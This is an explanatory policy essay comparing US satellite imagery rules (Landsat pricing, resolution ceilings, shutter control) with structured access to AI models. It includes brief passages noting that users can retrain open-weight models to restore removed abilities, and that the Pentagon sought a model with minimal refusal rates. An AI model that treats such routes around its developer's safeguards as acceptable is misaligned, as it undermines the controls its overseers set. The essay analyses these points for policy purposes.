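# What satellite imagery policy teaches about structured access to powerful AI models

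## What is restricted when access to satellite images or AI models is limited?

Satellite imagery policy consists of the laws, licences, prices and contracts that determine who may obtain images of the Earth from space, how detailed the images may be, and how soon after collection customers may have them. It took shape after 1972, when the United States launched the first satellite of Landsat, its civilian programme for imaging the land surface. Since then, governments have sold images, given them away, limited their resolution and cut off access to them in wartime.

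AI developers now face a comparable decision about their strongest models. They can publish a model for anyone to download, offer it to everyone through an online service with safeguards, or reserve it for users they have vetted. The last two options are forms of structured access, in which the developer keeps the model itself but lets people use it through a channel it controls, with limits on who can use it and for what.

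### What an imaging satellite produces

An imaging satellite measures the light or radar echo that reaches it from the ground and records it as a grid of numbers. Each cell of the grid becomes one pixel of the image, showing a small patch of ground. The operator sends the grid to a receiving station, corrects it for distortion and delivers it as an image file. US licences regulate this "unenhanced data", which is the data the satellite collected with only basic processing applied.

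Optical satellites need daylight and a clear sky, but synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out its own radio pulses, so it works at night and through cloud. According to the OECD, the US Geological Survey counted 472 Earth observation satellites in orbit in 2024, of which governments ran 202 and private operators ran 270.

How much a user can learn from a satellite image depends first on its ground resolution, the width of ground that each pixel covers. A smaller width means a sharper image. NASA's *Picturing a Pixel* shows that a Landsat pixel, which is 30 m wide, is about the size of a baseball diamond. According to NOAA, the US oceans and weather agency, a user can watch a city spread at that resolution but cannot make out individual houses.

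Analysts rate sharper images on a ten-level scale that ties each level to things a trained person can pick out. The official list, in the Federation of American Scientists' *National Image Interpretability Rating Scales*, gives a distance for each level. This is the size of the smallest detail an analyst can resolve, which is coarser than a single pixel. Images with 0.3 m pixels earn a rating of 5.7, according to GIM International's *Higher-resolution Satellite Imagery for Global Applications*. The distance roughly halves with each level up, so a 1 m image, with pixels 3.3 times as wide, should rate about 1.7 levels lower, near level 4. At that level an analyst can identify large fighter aircraft by type, tell groups of tracked vehicles from groups of field artillery, and detect an open missile silo door.

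According to the satellite operator, 0.3 m images show manhole covers, fire hydrants, building vents and the utility lines above a residential street. The official scale suggests similar detail, since spotting the spare tyre on a medium-sized truck is a level 6 task. Reading the truck's number plate is a task for level 9, the top of the scale, and 0.3 m images are far too coarse for that.

How often a satellite photographs a place matters as well as how sharp its images are. According to NASA, Landsat 8 and Landsat 9 together image each place every eight days. That is often enough to follow deforestation or the state of a crop, but a military convoy can arrive and leave between passes. Vantor, an American company with ten imaging satellites, advertises up to 15 passes a day over the same spot, and Vantor (2026) announced more satellites that would allow a pass as often as every 15 minutes.

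Another limit is the release delay, the time between taking an image and letting users have it. The US Geological Survey (USGS) makes new Landsat scenes available within six hours. Vantor advertises a downlink as fast as 15 minutes after collection, which is a best case. A delay of a few hours makes no difference to someone mapping farmland, but it may be too long for someone targeting a moving vehicle.

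### What an AI developer can release

A current AI model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights. The developer trains the model by adjusting the weights until it performs well at tasks such as writing text or code. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. If the developer lets anyone download them, the model is called open-weight.

The developer can instead keep the weights on its own computers and let others use the model, for free or for a fee. A person types a request into a website, or another company's software sends one through a programming interface, and the user receives only the model's answer, not a copy of the weights.

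A developer that runs such a service can also block some requests. It can train the model to refuse them, use a separate filter to check the model's inputs or outputs, or set usage rules and close the accounts of people who break them. Some developers may use a trusted-access programme to give vetted users a stronger or less restricted model than the public gets.

### Where the idea of structured access comes from

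The term "structured access" and the argument for it come from Toby Shevlane, then a researcher at the University of Oxford. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) defines it as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user, which the developer constructs "through technical and often bureaucratic means". The interaction should prevent the user from doing harm with the system, on purpose or by accident, and from escaping the restrictions by modifying the system or building a copy. OpenAI had already taken roughly this approach with its GPT-3 language models, which approved users could reach only online.

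People who worried about releasing AI research had previously asked mostly which information to publish and which to withhold. Shevlane thought this question too narrow, because a file of model weights is both information and a tool. Partial disclosure can work with facts, since a state may reveal one number and keep another secret. It works badly with know-how, because a user who knows enough to do something harmless usually knows enough to do something harmful. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its developers worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users couldn't use the model without that code, but those who found a substitute online had full use of it.

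Lending out the tool avoids this dilemma, and Shevlane compares it to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. For example, a developer that does not want its model to diagnose patients can turn away customers who plan to use it for that, instead of removing medicine from the training data. Modification and reproduction controls keep users from getting around those rules. Without them, a user could retrain the model to regain an ability the developer had deliberately left out.

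Both groups of controls work better when the model stays on the developer's machines. The developer can watch how people use it, cut off those who break the rules, limit the number of queries, and offer different levels of access to different customers. With GPT-3, OpenAI treated extracting keywords as generally safe, prohibited spam, and judged uses such as writing social media posts case by case. A developer can also withdraw a dangerous ability it discovers after launch. This isn't possible once it has shared the weights, because it cannot recall them or stop the first recipients from passing them on.

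Shevlane also considers protections for software that runs on the user's own hardware. A developer can encrypt the weights so that the model performs well only with a secret key, or make the model so sensitive to changes that trying to retrain it ruins its performance. Some products, such as self-driving cars, need a local copy because they cannot count on a connection. But the developer cannot see what the user does with a local copy, and Shevlane calls this approach "an uphill struggle".

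Online access also has drawbacks. Outside researchers can no longer freely examine a model's internals, and a university laboratory may not be able to afford the servers and staff to host its own models. To support outside research, Shevlane proposes supervised access, in which an outsider sends in an analysis tool and the developer runs it and returns the results. For small laboratories, the paper suggests a shared host that would serve many developers' models under common rules.

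A more political objection is that structured access gives companies power. Shevlane replies that open release lets each person use the technology but gives them no say in how others use it, and that wide availability often helps those who are already strong. For example, anyone can buy handcuffs, but this has not spread the power to arrest people. This is a fair point against the idea that openness equalises power by itself, but it does not show that a company will use its discretion well. Shevlane accepts this by proposing that governments or independent bodies set standards for who gets access to which capabilities.

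### The levers that both fields share

Regulators and suppliers in both fields have more to adjust than a simple choice between open and closed. The table sets out six levers.

| Lever | Satellite example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Landsat images, free under a 2008 policy | Free download of open weights; paid use online |
| Capability ceiling | US sharpness limits pegged to foreign rivals | Only small versions of GPT-2 at first |
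| Place or subject | Limits on US firms over sensitive sites | No spam with GPT-3 |
| Time | Planet's 2026 hold on Middle East images | Withdrawing a capability after launch |
| Identity of the user | Draft US contract: government-approved users only | Trusted-access programmes |
| Licensing of the supplier | US licence for private imaging satellites | Shevlane's proposal for government access standards |

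Price seems to be the least restrictive limit on access. All Landsat data in the government archive are now free to download, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Landsat 9 and the Future of the Sustainable Land Imaging Program*. For commercial data, the price depends on who gets access. GAO's *National Security Space* (2026) found that the US Department of Defense usually buys a licence to use satellite data rather than the data themselves, and that the licence costs more as more people, organisations or countries gain the right to see them. Licences also differ in which satellites they cover. One large US government licence excludes the six newest high-resolution satellites in Vantor's fleet, according to the Polar Geospatial Center's *Vantor Satellite Constellation*.

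A ceiling on capability is a simple rule, but it restricts harmless uses along with harmful ones. OpenAI at first shared only smaller versions of GPT-2, an earlier language model, because it believed they would write less convincing fake news. As Shevlane points out, the smaller models were also worse at nearly everything else. Similarly, lowering the resolution of satellite images blurs farmers' fields as well as tanks. The ceiling for US satellites traditionally followed the best image that foreign suppliers sold or would soon sell, according to *Commercial Space Remote Sensing and Its Role in National Security*, a 2022 brief from CSIS, a Washington think tank. This is a test of foreign availability, meaning whether customers can already get the same product from suppliers outside the regulator's reach.

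Limits on place or subject are more selective. Google, for instance, built a facial recognition service that works only on a set list of celebrities, and it also restricts who may use it. For satellites, such limits apply to images of a particular location, but they bind only some operators. CSIS notes that a foreign company may photograph a site where the US government restricts US companies.

Limits on timing can be routine release delays or emergency stops. Shutter control is a government's legal power to order a licensed operator to temporarily stop collecting or distributing images. US rules call this order a limited-operations directive. An operator can also hold images back itself, and Altagrove's *Planet reports 42% increase in Q1 revenue* records that the American firm Planet Labs had a hold in place on Middle East imagery in 2026.

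AI companies are best equipped to restrict access by customer identity, because each customer has to log in. They can set looser or tighter limits for particular customers. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, used documents that came out through a lawsuit to report that the Pentagon wanted a tool from OpenAI with "minimal refusal rates". The nearest satellite case in the CSIS brief is a 2021 draft contract from the National Reconnaissance Office, the US agency that buys commercial images for the military and the intelligence services. One clause, once activated, would have required a contractor to permanently withhold images of a chosen area from everyone except government-approved users. CSIS objected that this would damage businesses that depend on tracking change over time, while companies outside the contract, including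 foreign ones, could keep selling images.

Licensing the supplier comes before these other limits, because a government can write them into the licence. Few governments have a licensing system for satellites. The OECD lists Canada, France, Germany, Japan and the United States among its members with explicit rules in 2024. Japan's licensing threshold for optical sensors is the ability to distinguish targets such as vehicles and ships to within two metres. In the United States, the Department of Commerce issues licences after consulting the military, the intelligence agencies and the State Department.

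### Why compare images with models

Satellite images and AI models are both dual use, meaning they can serve harmless and harmful ends. The OECD observes that satellites that track illegal fishing can often detect troop movements too. A language model that drafts essays can also draft disinformation, and Shevlane adds that a model built only for good purposes can be modified for bad ones. In both fields, the case for a restriction depends on marginal risk, the extra risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. For example, releasing an image of an airbase adds little risk if a rival company already sells a sharper one.

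The best products also come from a small number of suppliers. The National Reconnaissance Office buys its optical images from three companies, Vantor, Planet Labs and BlackSky, under a contract worth $4 billion, according to GAO. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded contracts of up to $200 million each to four AI companies, xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, as Fortune (2025) reported. Both markets have other suppliers, including foreign ones, but a government can reach most of the leading domestic firms by writing to a handful of companies.

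Those letters may come from a regulator or from a customer. A CSIS brief describes the US government as both in the satellite business, and warns that a dominant buyer's special requirements can distort the market and leave less variety for everyone else. Three satellite-data companies that have an interest in lighter rules helped pay for the brief, though the government's double role is not in dispute. The government is a large customer for AI too. The Pentagon's internal AI portal offered staff Google's Gemini, then added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok in August 2026 (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). A customer of that size can also leave. By September, the department was reportedly preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

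This complicates Shevlane's answer to the worry about company power. Shevlane looked to governments to set standards to hold developers to account, and also imagined developers refusing to serve governments that wanted AI for political repression. In the request Biddle reported, a government department wanted the model to refuse less.

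## What happened when Landsat images were sold and then given away?

The US government raised, cut and finally abolished the price of Landsat images, while the product stayed much the same. A standard image, called a scene, covers about 185 km by 170 km of ground. A scene with 30 m pixels cost $2,800 on digital tape in 1982, at least $4,400 at one point in 1985, $600 in 1999 and nothing from late 2008. Anyone could buy a scene at these prices, so the record is close to a test of how price affects use, though not a clean one, because computers and the internet changed over the same years.

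### Cheap prints and expensive tapes

After NASA launched the first Landsat in 1972, USGS archived and distributed the images. Its prices included the cost of copying an image but not the cost of taking it, according to *The Availability of Landsat Data* (Draeger, Holm and colleagues, 1997). A photograph cost between $8 and $50, and a scene on digital tape cost $200. Most buyers wanted photographs because using a tape required a mainframe computer. Sales peaked at about 250,000 scenes in 1976, according to USGS's *Annual Landsat Data Distribution with Cost per Scene from 1972 to 2007*, but annual revenue was only about $3 million.

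Officials hoped that users would eventually pay for the whole system. In 1979 the government moved Landsat from NASA to NOAA, whose planners expected that raising prices five to ten times would bring in $30 million to $40 million a year. Assuming sales also grew steadily, they projected $140 million a year by 2000. Congress passed the Land Remote Sensing Commercialization Act in 1984, and a private company, EOSAT, took over Landsat the following year. The Office of Technology Assessment, then Congress's adviser on technology, noted that EOSAT's contract gave it the right to set prices. EOSAT also barred customers from sharing the images they bought.

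Later accounts give peak prices anywhere between $2,800 and $6,000. The price lists in Draeger and colleagues explain most of the spread.

| Year | Seller | Price of one digital scene |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | USGS | $200 (80 m pixels) |
| 1982 | NOAA | $650 (80 m); $2,800 (30 m) |
| 1985 | NOAA | $4,400, plus a $1,600 acquisition fee (30 m) |
| 1985 | EOSAT | $3,300, plus a $1,600 acquisition fee (30 m) |
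| 1990 | EOSAT | $3,960 (30 m) |
| 1996 | EOSAT | $4,400 for the public; $2,500 for government and affiliates (30 m) |
| 1999 | USGS | $600 (30 m) |
| 2008 | USGS | Free |

The $2,800 was NOAA's first price for images from a new, sharper sensor. *Opening the archive* (Wulder, Masek and colleagues, 2012) gives $4,400 as the top price, which matches both NOAA's last list and EOSAT's public price a decade later. The $6,000 comes from the National Geospatial Advisory Committee's *Evaluation of a Range of Landsat Data Cost Sharing Models* (2019). It is probably NOAA's $4,400 plus the acquisition fee, although the committee attributes it to EOSAT. EOSAT's first price was $4,900 including the fee, close to the $5,000 that Geospatial World gives for the private era. None of these prices is adjusted for inflation.

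The increases did raise money. Reported US sales grew from $2.2 million in 1979 to $10.0 million in 1989, and peaked at $14.6 million in 1991. Even the peak was only about a tenth of NOAA's projection for 2000, and sales never covered more than a fraction of the programme's costs.

Between 1979 and 1989 the average price of a photograph rose from $15 to $150, and annual sales fell from about 134,000 to under 4,000. The average price of a tape rose from $200 to $1,000, yet annual tape sales tripled to about 9,100. Buyers with computers evidently valued digital data enough to pay five times as much for it. Some buyers would probably have switched from photographs to tapes even if prices had not risen, so the fall in total sales overstates the effect of the price increases. EOSAT also blamed the fall on competition from subsidised foreign satellites, such as France's SPOT.

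Price had a clearer effect on who bought the images. Universities and colleges paid $177,000 for more than 25,000 photographs and 270 tapes in 1976, and $330,000 for about 400 photographs and 380 tapes in 1988. By then the main customers were a few government agencies and some ambitious companies, while schools, local governments and poorer countries were buying much less. At a United Nations meeting that year, the heads of remote sensing centres in Indonesia and Pakistan complained about the cost.

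Some customers kept buying images but couldn't afford enough of them, and their work suffered. In 1990 California set out to map 40 million acres of hardwood rangeland. Images from a single date cost over $200,000, so the state bought only one set. A second set from another season would have helped distinguish evergreen from deciduous trees, since only deciduous trees lose their leaves.

### The return to cost pricing

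Federal agencies had trouble with the prices too. NASA and NOAA needed a global set of images to calibrate new instruments, and EOSAT quoted them $50 million. According to the National Geospatial Advisory Committee, this quote became a major reason for changing the law.

The Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992 ended the commercial experiment. Congress found that the cost of Landsat data had "impeded the use of such data for scientific purposes", according to USGS's *NLI Fees and Landsat Data Products*. The act capped the price of images from the next generation of satellites at the extra cost of producing, copying and delivering the data a user requested, with nothing added for the satellite. It also required the government to offer its data to all users on the same terms, except where national security was at stake. A trusted-access programme for AI does nearly the opposite, since its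 purpose is to treat users differently.

The transition took years because EOSAT kept its rights to recent images from Landsats 4 and 5. In the meantime, the price depended on who was buying. According to NASA, by October 1996 EOSAT could charge government agencies and affiliated researchers no more than $2,500 for a new scene, while the public paid $4,400. Affiliated users who wanted recent images from the government archive had to sign a certification form and could share the data only within the approved group and for non-commercial purposes.

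NASA launched Landsat 7 in April 1999, and USGS sold its images for $600 a scene with no limits on sharing. This forced Space Imaging, the private seller of Landsat images, to lower its prices. Via Satellite (2000) reported that the company had cut its range from $2,500–$3,350 to $600–$1,675. It gave up its distribution rights in 2002.

Relying on sales also left USGS financially exposed to satellite faults. When Landsat 7 developed one in 2003, the agency lost most of its sales income. In January 2008, USGS and NASA officials signed a policy to make the images free, and USGS announced the policy that April. Landsat 7 images became free late that year, and the older archive followed in early 2009.

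### What free release did

USGS distributed about 25,000 scenes in 2001, its best year under the $600 price, and about 2.5 million in 2010, according to Wulder and colleagues. Their table of downloads adds up to 2.8 million for 2010. USGS's *Fifteen years of Open Data Allows Advancements in Landsat Use and Research* (2023) gives a lower figure of 19,000 for 2001, but it counts only Landsat 7 images and uses fiscal years. Either way, distribution rose about a hundredfold. The rise is less dramatic when measured from 1976, when users bought ten times as many scenes as in 2001, mostly as cheap photographs.

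Free access also changed the kind of work researchers did. When scenes cost money, a researcher studying change could cover a large area at long intervals or a small area at short ones. Once scenes were free, researchers began to process every usable image of a place to follow how it changed. *Benefits of Open Availability of Landsat Data* (Parcher, 2012) gives the example of a map of Mexico's forests made with Google Earth Engine, an online service for analysing satellite images. The map used 53,000 scenes, which 1,000 computers processed in less than a day. At $600 each, the scenes would have cost $31.8 million.

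Parcher also reported a 170% increase in scientific and educational users. Wulder and colleagues describe an "explosion" of work on trends in forest cover, along with new studies of cities, rangelands and coasts. Education went from one of the smallest categories of use to one of the largest, according to USGS, and more than 35 US states began or expanded their use of the images. Users had downloaded 100 million scenes by March 2020.

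The government gave up little income by giving the images away. Revenue in the record year was at most $15 million, the price of 25,000 scenes at $600 each. Reported figures for other years are lower. The advisory committee puts sales revenue at $4 million in 1999 and $11 million in 2002, while Geospatial World gives $4.5 million to $5 million for 2001. Much of this came from federal agencies and universities, so the government was partly paying itself. Landsat 8 cost roughly $900 million to build and launch, judging by a comparison in the committee's report. Even $15 million a year in sales would have taken 60 years to cover that.

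### How much of the rise was due to price

Free release coincided with a change in delivery. Until 2008, a customer ordered a scene, and staff retrieved it and wrote it to a disc. In 2009 USGS moved to an automated system that let anyone download a standard product. Storage, processing power and bandwidth had also become much cheaper. The images were easier to use too, because scientists had improved the calibration of the sensors and the standard product now came with corrections for hills and valleys, which users previously had to make themselves.

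Better technology alone can't explain why use of Landsat images rose when it did. Computers and internet connections improved every year after 2001, yet annual sales never beat that year's record while the price was $600. The 2003 fault on Landsat 7 partly explains this. Total downloads then reached one million in August 2009, within a year of the archive's opening. Ordinary progress in computing is too gradual to produce a jump like that, though the switch from discs to downloads could have contributed a good deal.

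The earlier price cut roughly shows the effect of a lower price without instant delivery. USGS shipped about 7,000 tapes in 1989, when 30 m scenes cost $3,600, and distributed 25,000 scenes in 2001 at $600 each. Distribution rose three- to fourfold over those twelve years, partly because of a new satellite, better computers and the freedom to share. Most of the later hundredfold rise must therefore have come from making the images free and instantly available at the same time.

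The move to online delivery and the move to free data were also linked by law. The 1992 act let USGS charge only for the cost of filling a request, so automation lowered the price it was allowed to charge. Each download cost the agency about $0.10, less than sending a bill would have, which removed the practical reason to charge. Ending charges also let USGS scrap its ageing billing system.

Downloads are also an imperfect measure of use. When images are free, someone may download a hundred and discard most of them instead of looking carefully for a cloudless one, as they would if each cost $600. The change in research methods is better evidence of a benefit, because the new methods need far more images than most laboratories could have bought.

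### What the images are worth to users

Since nobody pays for Landsat images any more, economists have to estimate their value another way. *Valuing geospatial information* (Loomis, Koontz and colleagues, 2015) used contingent valuation, a survey method that asks people what they would pay for something they now get free. Established US users valued a scene at an average of $912. New users, and those who had returned once the images became free, valued it at $367. Across the 2.38 million scenes that US users downloaded, the total value came to $1.8 billion, or 120 times the ceiling on revenue in 2001.

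Survey respondents did not have to pay the amounts they stated, and multiplying a per-scene value by the number of scenes overstates the value to heavy users. At $912 a scene, the images for the Mexican forest map would be worth $48 million, surely more than its makers would have paid. But even if the survey overstated the total value tenfold, the true value would still be twelve times the revenue ceiling.

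The survey evidence on fees is more mixed than the totals suggest. Loomis and colleagues calculated that charging $100 a scene would cause an efficiency loss of $37.5 million a year, only about 2% of the estimated benefit. Yet a later USGS study, summarised by NASA, found that a $56 fee would drive away half the users and that only 17% would pay $183. These findings can both be true if the users who leave are mostly those who value the images least. A small fee would then reduce the measured benefit only slightly while shutting out much of the public, including people whose work might later prove useful to others. Surveys of what users would pay do not measure those later benefits.

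More recent estimates are much higher. USGS (2019) put the worldwide benefit at $2.19 billion for 2011 and $3.45 billion for 2017, and the estimate for 2023 is $25.6 billion. According to USGS's *Landsat’s Economic Value increases to $25.6 Billion in 2023*, the value per scene had roughly doubled since 2017, from about $190 to $390, but greater use was the main cause of the increase. Dividing the totals by these values implies about 18 million scenes in 2017 and 66 million in 2023. Some of that growth may come from wider counting. The 2017 figure left out scenes that cloud companies downloaded, and USGS has offered the archive through the cloud since late 2020.

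### The attempt to bring back fees

In early 2017 the leaders of the Department of the Interior, which oversees USGS, asked the agency to consider charging for Landsat data again. USGS passed the question to the Landsat Advisory Group, part of the National Geospatial Advisory Committee. In August 2018 USGS widened the request to include other ways of sharing costs. In its 2019 report, the group advised against any fee for standard images.

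Its main reason was that a fee would raise little money. Companies and universities already held copies of the archive and could give them away, so nobody would need to buy old scenes from the government. For new scenes, most users could switch to the free Sentinel-2 images from Europe's Copernicus programme. Many of the largest users were federal agencies, whose payments would only move money within the government. The group thought the fees might cost more to collect than they brought in.

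Charging companies but not researchers would be hard to enforce, because digital files are easy to copy and the US government cannot copyright its own data. The group also considered charging for immediate access and releasing images free after a delay, but few people need images immediately, and those who do are often responding to disasters or monitoring food supplies, mostly for governments. The group was more open to selling sharper images or images taken to order while keeping the standard product free, but warned that the government would then compete with private satellite companies.

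The group was not neutral, since all its members supported free data and its report was written partly by employees of Google, Esri and Maxar, companies that distribute Landsat images or build on them. But its case against fees does not depend on its good faith, because anyone could confirm that the free copies and the European alternative existed. The 1992 act was also an obstacle to fees, because it still capped the price at the cost of filling a request.

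### Who will pay for the next satellite

Making the images free did not settle who should pay for the satellites, and by late 2026 that question was open again. USGS and NASA had been planning a successor, Landsat Next, but the White House's budget request for fiscal 2026 called for a cheaper design. In October 2025 the Landsat Next Mission Alternatives Assessment Team (2025) gave the two agencies a review of ten options, including scaled-down versions of the planned mission and near-copies of Landsat 9. USGS's *Landsat Next* now describes a mission called Landsat 10, which is expected to launch in 2031. It would pass over each place every 18 days, with pixels of 10 to 20 m in most of its colour bands.

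The administration's budget request for fiscal 2027 would cut NASA's science budget by 46%, from $7.25 billion to $3.9 billion, according to The Planetary Society's *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*. For Landsat, OKDiario quotes the request as supporting "one final government satellite" and then "a phased transition to a commercial solution". Congress decides the final budget. If Landsat does become commercial, the government could avoid a return to EOSAT's prices by buying images in bulk and giving them away. But if it bought a licence for its own use only, the public could lose free access to new images even with the 2008 policy still in place.

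### Which conditions hold for AI

Free release suited Landsat because taxpayers had already paid for the satellites, each extra copy cost almost nothing, and 30 m images were of little use for planning an attack. The Department of Defense had, however, worried about sensitive information when the programme began.

Online access to an AI model doesn't meet these conditions well. Private investors pay for most of the leading models and expect a return. Every answer also takes computing time on the developer's machines, so a hundredfold increase in use could be very expensive. When Landsat downloads rose a hundredfold, USGS paid about ten cents for each one, and users did the analysis on their own computers or rented ones. A developer can offer some free use as advertising or charity, but the Landsat result is no reason to expect unlimited free use to pay for itself.

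Open weights are much closer to Landsat data on cost. Copying the file is cheap, and whoever downloads it pays to run it. But developing the original is hard to fund, because a company that lets anyone copy its product has trouble selling it. EOSAT dealt with this by forbidding customers to share images, and much of the public benefit was lost. Public funding would avoid this conflict for open models, as it did for Landsat. The fee study also shows that a release is hard to reverse. USGS could not have charged for its archive once others held copies, and a developer that publishes weights is in the same position.

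Landsat provides little evidence about the risk of misuse, however. Its users cannot sharpen a 30 m image enough to identify a vehicle's type, because the sensor never recorded that detail. An open-weight model, by contrast, can be retrained to gain abilities that its developer left out. The case for free release is therefore strongest for models that would pose little extra risk even after retraining.

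Subsidised research access is publicly funded, like Landsat, but differs in its cost per user. The main American example is the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing time, data and access to models that agencies and companies contribute. The National Science Foundation launched it as a pilot in January 2024, and in 2025 invited proposals for an operations centre to make it more permanent. Researchers have to apply because there is not enough computing for everyone.

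That makes it more like the small collection of scenes EOSAT once offered universities for a nominal fee than like the archive USGS opened in 2008. A grant can pay for a project that a reviewer already finds promising, but it helps less when someone must run thousands of tests on a model before knowing whether there is anything to find. California had a similar problem when it could afford only one set of images for a map that needed two.

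## Why did limits on the sharpness of private satellite images give way?

While the price of Landsat images rose and fell, the US government kept a separate limit on how sharp civilian images could be. In the late 1970s the limit was secret and stood at 10 m per pixel. By 2014 American companies were allowed to sell images with 0.25 m pixels, which fit 1,600 pixels into the area that one had covered. The government loosened the limit in steps, and before most of them a foreign supplier was selling, or preparing to sell, images as sharp as the US rules allowed or sharper.

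### From 10 m to 0.25 m

| Date | Ceiling | Legal instrument | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 10 m | Presidential Directive 37 (classified) | Secrecy around US spy satellites |
| 1988 | 10 m ceiling dropped | Reagan's national space policy | French 10 m images (1986) and Soviet 5 m images (1987) |
| 1993 | 3 m, in the first private licence | Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992 | Pressure from US companies |
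| 1994 | 1 m | Presidential Decision Directive 23 (PDD-23) | Russian 2 m images (1992) and foreign plans |
| 2000 | 0.5 m, after a 24-hour delay | New licences | Foreign plans for 1 m satellites |
| 2014 | 0.25 m | Changed licence conditions | French 0.5 m images and a sharper American satellite |

The first limit, 10 m, applied to the government's own civilian satellites, because there were no private ones. Accounts of the period usually trace it to a directive that Jimmy Carter signed in May 1978. Spy satellites could already show objects 6 feet (1.8 m) across by 1970, according to The New Atlantis' *The Open Sky*, and the agency that ran them remained secret until 1992. The limit kept civilian images much less sharp than those from spy satellites. It had little effect on Landsat users, since Landsat's pixels were 80 m and later 30 m wide.

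France launched SPOT, its first commercial imaging satellite, in February 1986. Its black-and-white images had 10 m pixels, right at the American ceiling, and within months newspapers printed its pictures of the damaged Chernobyl reactor. A Soviet agency began to export 5 m images the next year. The ceiling now kept private American satellites from taking images as sharp as those their country's main adversary sold abroad, and Ronald Reagan dropped it in early 1988.

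The 1984 act let companies apply for a licence, but they still had little reason to build a satellite because the act required them to sell every image to every customer on the same terms. The 1992 act removed that requirement for privately funded satellites and gave the Commerce Department 120 days to decide on an application. Lockheed applied in June 1993 to sell images with 1 m resolution, but it waited ten months while government agencies argued over whether to let it.

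Bill Clinton settled the argument in March 1994 by signing PDD-23. Under its public summary, officials would look favourably on a satellite if images of similar quality were already on the world market or planned for it. The summary gave no figure for resolution. In return, operators had to keep records of what they photographed and accept interruptions in a crisis. Lockheed got its licence the following month. Its joint venture, Space Imaging, lost its first satellite in a launch failure in April 1999. That September it put Ikonos into orbit, the first commercial satellite to take images with pixels of about 1 m.

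After that, American satellites sometimes took sharper images than their owners could sell. GeoEye-1, launched in 2008, took images with 0.41 m pixels, but its owner had to coarsen them to 0.5 m for everyone except the US government and buyers the government approved, which discarded about a third of the pixels. The company that became DigitalGlobe asked in 1999 for permission to sell 0.25 m images and received it in June 2014, two months before it launched its sharpest satellite, WorldView-3.

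WorldView-3's pixels were 31 cm wide, so CSIS overstates the sharpness of mid-2010s images when it describes 25 cm or better as the norm. The new 25 cm limit was finer than anything the satellite's operator could deliver, so it no longer restricted ordinary optical images. The limit dropped again, to 16 cm, in August 2023, according to The New Atlantis.

### The case for a ceiling and the case against

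The security case for limits starts with how much more a sharper image reveals. A 10 m image falls near level 1 on the official rating scale, where an analyst can tell runways from taxiways at a large airfield. A 1 m image is enough to identify the large fighter aircraft parked there. A government with no satellites, or an armed group with some money, could therefore buy images that only the superpowers used to have. Once an image was sold, nobody could take it back.

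People could defend a limit on image sharpness without expecting it to last, because even a few years' delay gives armed forces time to build shelters, practise camouflage and learn when satellites pass overhead. While American companies led the market, limiting them also came close to limiting everyone. Brothers (2020) later judged in *Kyl-Bingaman Update*, a briefing for the NOAA office that licenses imaging satellites, that one such limit worked as long as most imaging satellites were under US jurisdiction.

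The industry answered that the rules meant to exploit this lead would end it. A satellite takes years to build and costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so investors need to know in advance what the company may sell. If an American company cannot offer a sharp image, the customer can buy it from a French one, and US officials have no legal power over that company in a crisis. The US government also relies on American operators for its own images, and it pays more if they have fewer other customers.

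According to The New Atlantis, the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies long objected to licensing commercial radar satellites, and foreign companies met the growing demand instead. XpressSAR, a Virginia company licensed in 2015, was still planning its first launches for 2024. The Finnish company ICEYE had already signed a contract in August 2022 to supply Ukraine with radar images. Licensing delays may not fully explain XpressSAR's late start, since a start-up can also fail to launch for lack of money.

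A ceiling on sharpness also restricts civilian users. WorldView-3 can photograph the ground in short-wave infrared, which passes through smoke. When forests burned in Alberta in 2016, DigitalGlobe supplied infrared images that showed where the fires were, but its licence required it to reduce their resolution first. Walter Scott, the company's founder, complained that this discarded 75% of the data. Doubling the width of each pixel would be expected to cause that loss, since it replaces four pixels with one.

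Both sides could accept PDD-23 because they disagreed mainly about timing. A domestic ban protects very little if a foreign company already sells equally good images. If the company is only planning to sell them, a ban may give the government a few useful years, at the risk that the company builds its satellite and keeps the customers. DigitalGlobe's fifteen-year wait suggests that officials still valued those first few years highly, though a wait that long is hard to justify as time to prepare.

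### A ceiling for one country

In 1996 Congress wrote a similar test into law for Israel alone. The Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, part of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 1997, lets a US agency license the collection or sale of satellite images of Israel only if they are "no more detailed or precise than" those available from commercial sources. The amendment gives no numerical limit. Regulators read "commercial sources" as foreign ones, and in 1998 they set the limit at 2 m, the sharpness of the images Russia was selling. Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists told NPR that no equivalent rule protects the United States itself (Michigan Public, 2023).

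The security argument was stronger for the limit on images of Israel than for a worldwide limit. Israel is small, has armed enemies close by and keeps some military sites secret, and i24NEWS noted that sharper images might expose those sites. The same report found that regulators also applied the limit to the West Bank and Gaza, although the law mentions only Israel.

The ceiling stayed at 2 m for 22 years, even though it was supposed to tighten or loosen automatically as the foreign market changed. The European aerospace company Airbus was selling 0.5 m images from its French-built Pléiades satellites by 2012, and American companies were selling equally sharp images of most of the world. Al-Shabaka's *Satellite Imagery and the Palestine-Israel Exception* puts the average resolution of images of large parts of the Middle East and North Africa at around 0.5 m. A 0.5 m image has 16 times as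 many pixels as a 2 m image of the same ground.

Two Oxford archaeologists, Andrea Zerbini and Michael Fradley, showed in the journal *Space Policy* that Congress had meant the 2 m limit to follow the foreign market. People had generally assumed it was fixed censorship, according to the University of Oxford's *Scientists call for ‘open skies’ imagery over Israel and Palestine*. Zerbini and Fradley also showed that Airbus and others were already selling much sharper images. Israel's own mapping agency had put good images of the country on its website, as the University of Oxford later noted.

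NOAA's licensing office reviewed the limit in 2018 and kept it. One reason may be its standard of proof, which required foreign images to be "readily and consistently available". The office did not count images from satellites whose home governments restricted the resolution of sales. The standard is a sensible precaution against relaxing a limit because of a single image, but it also makes it easy to conclude that nothing has changed.

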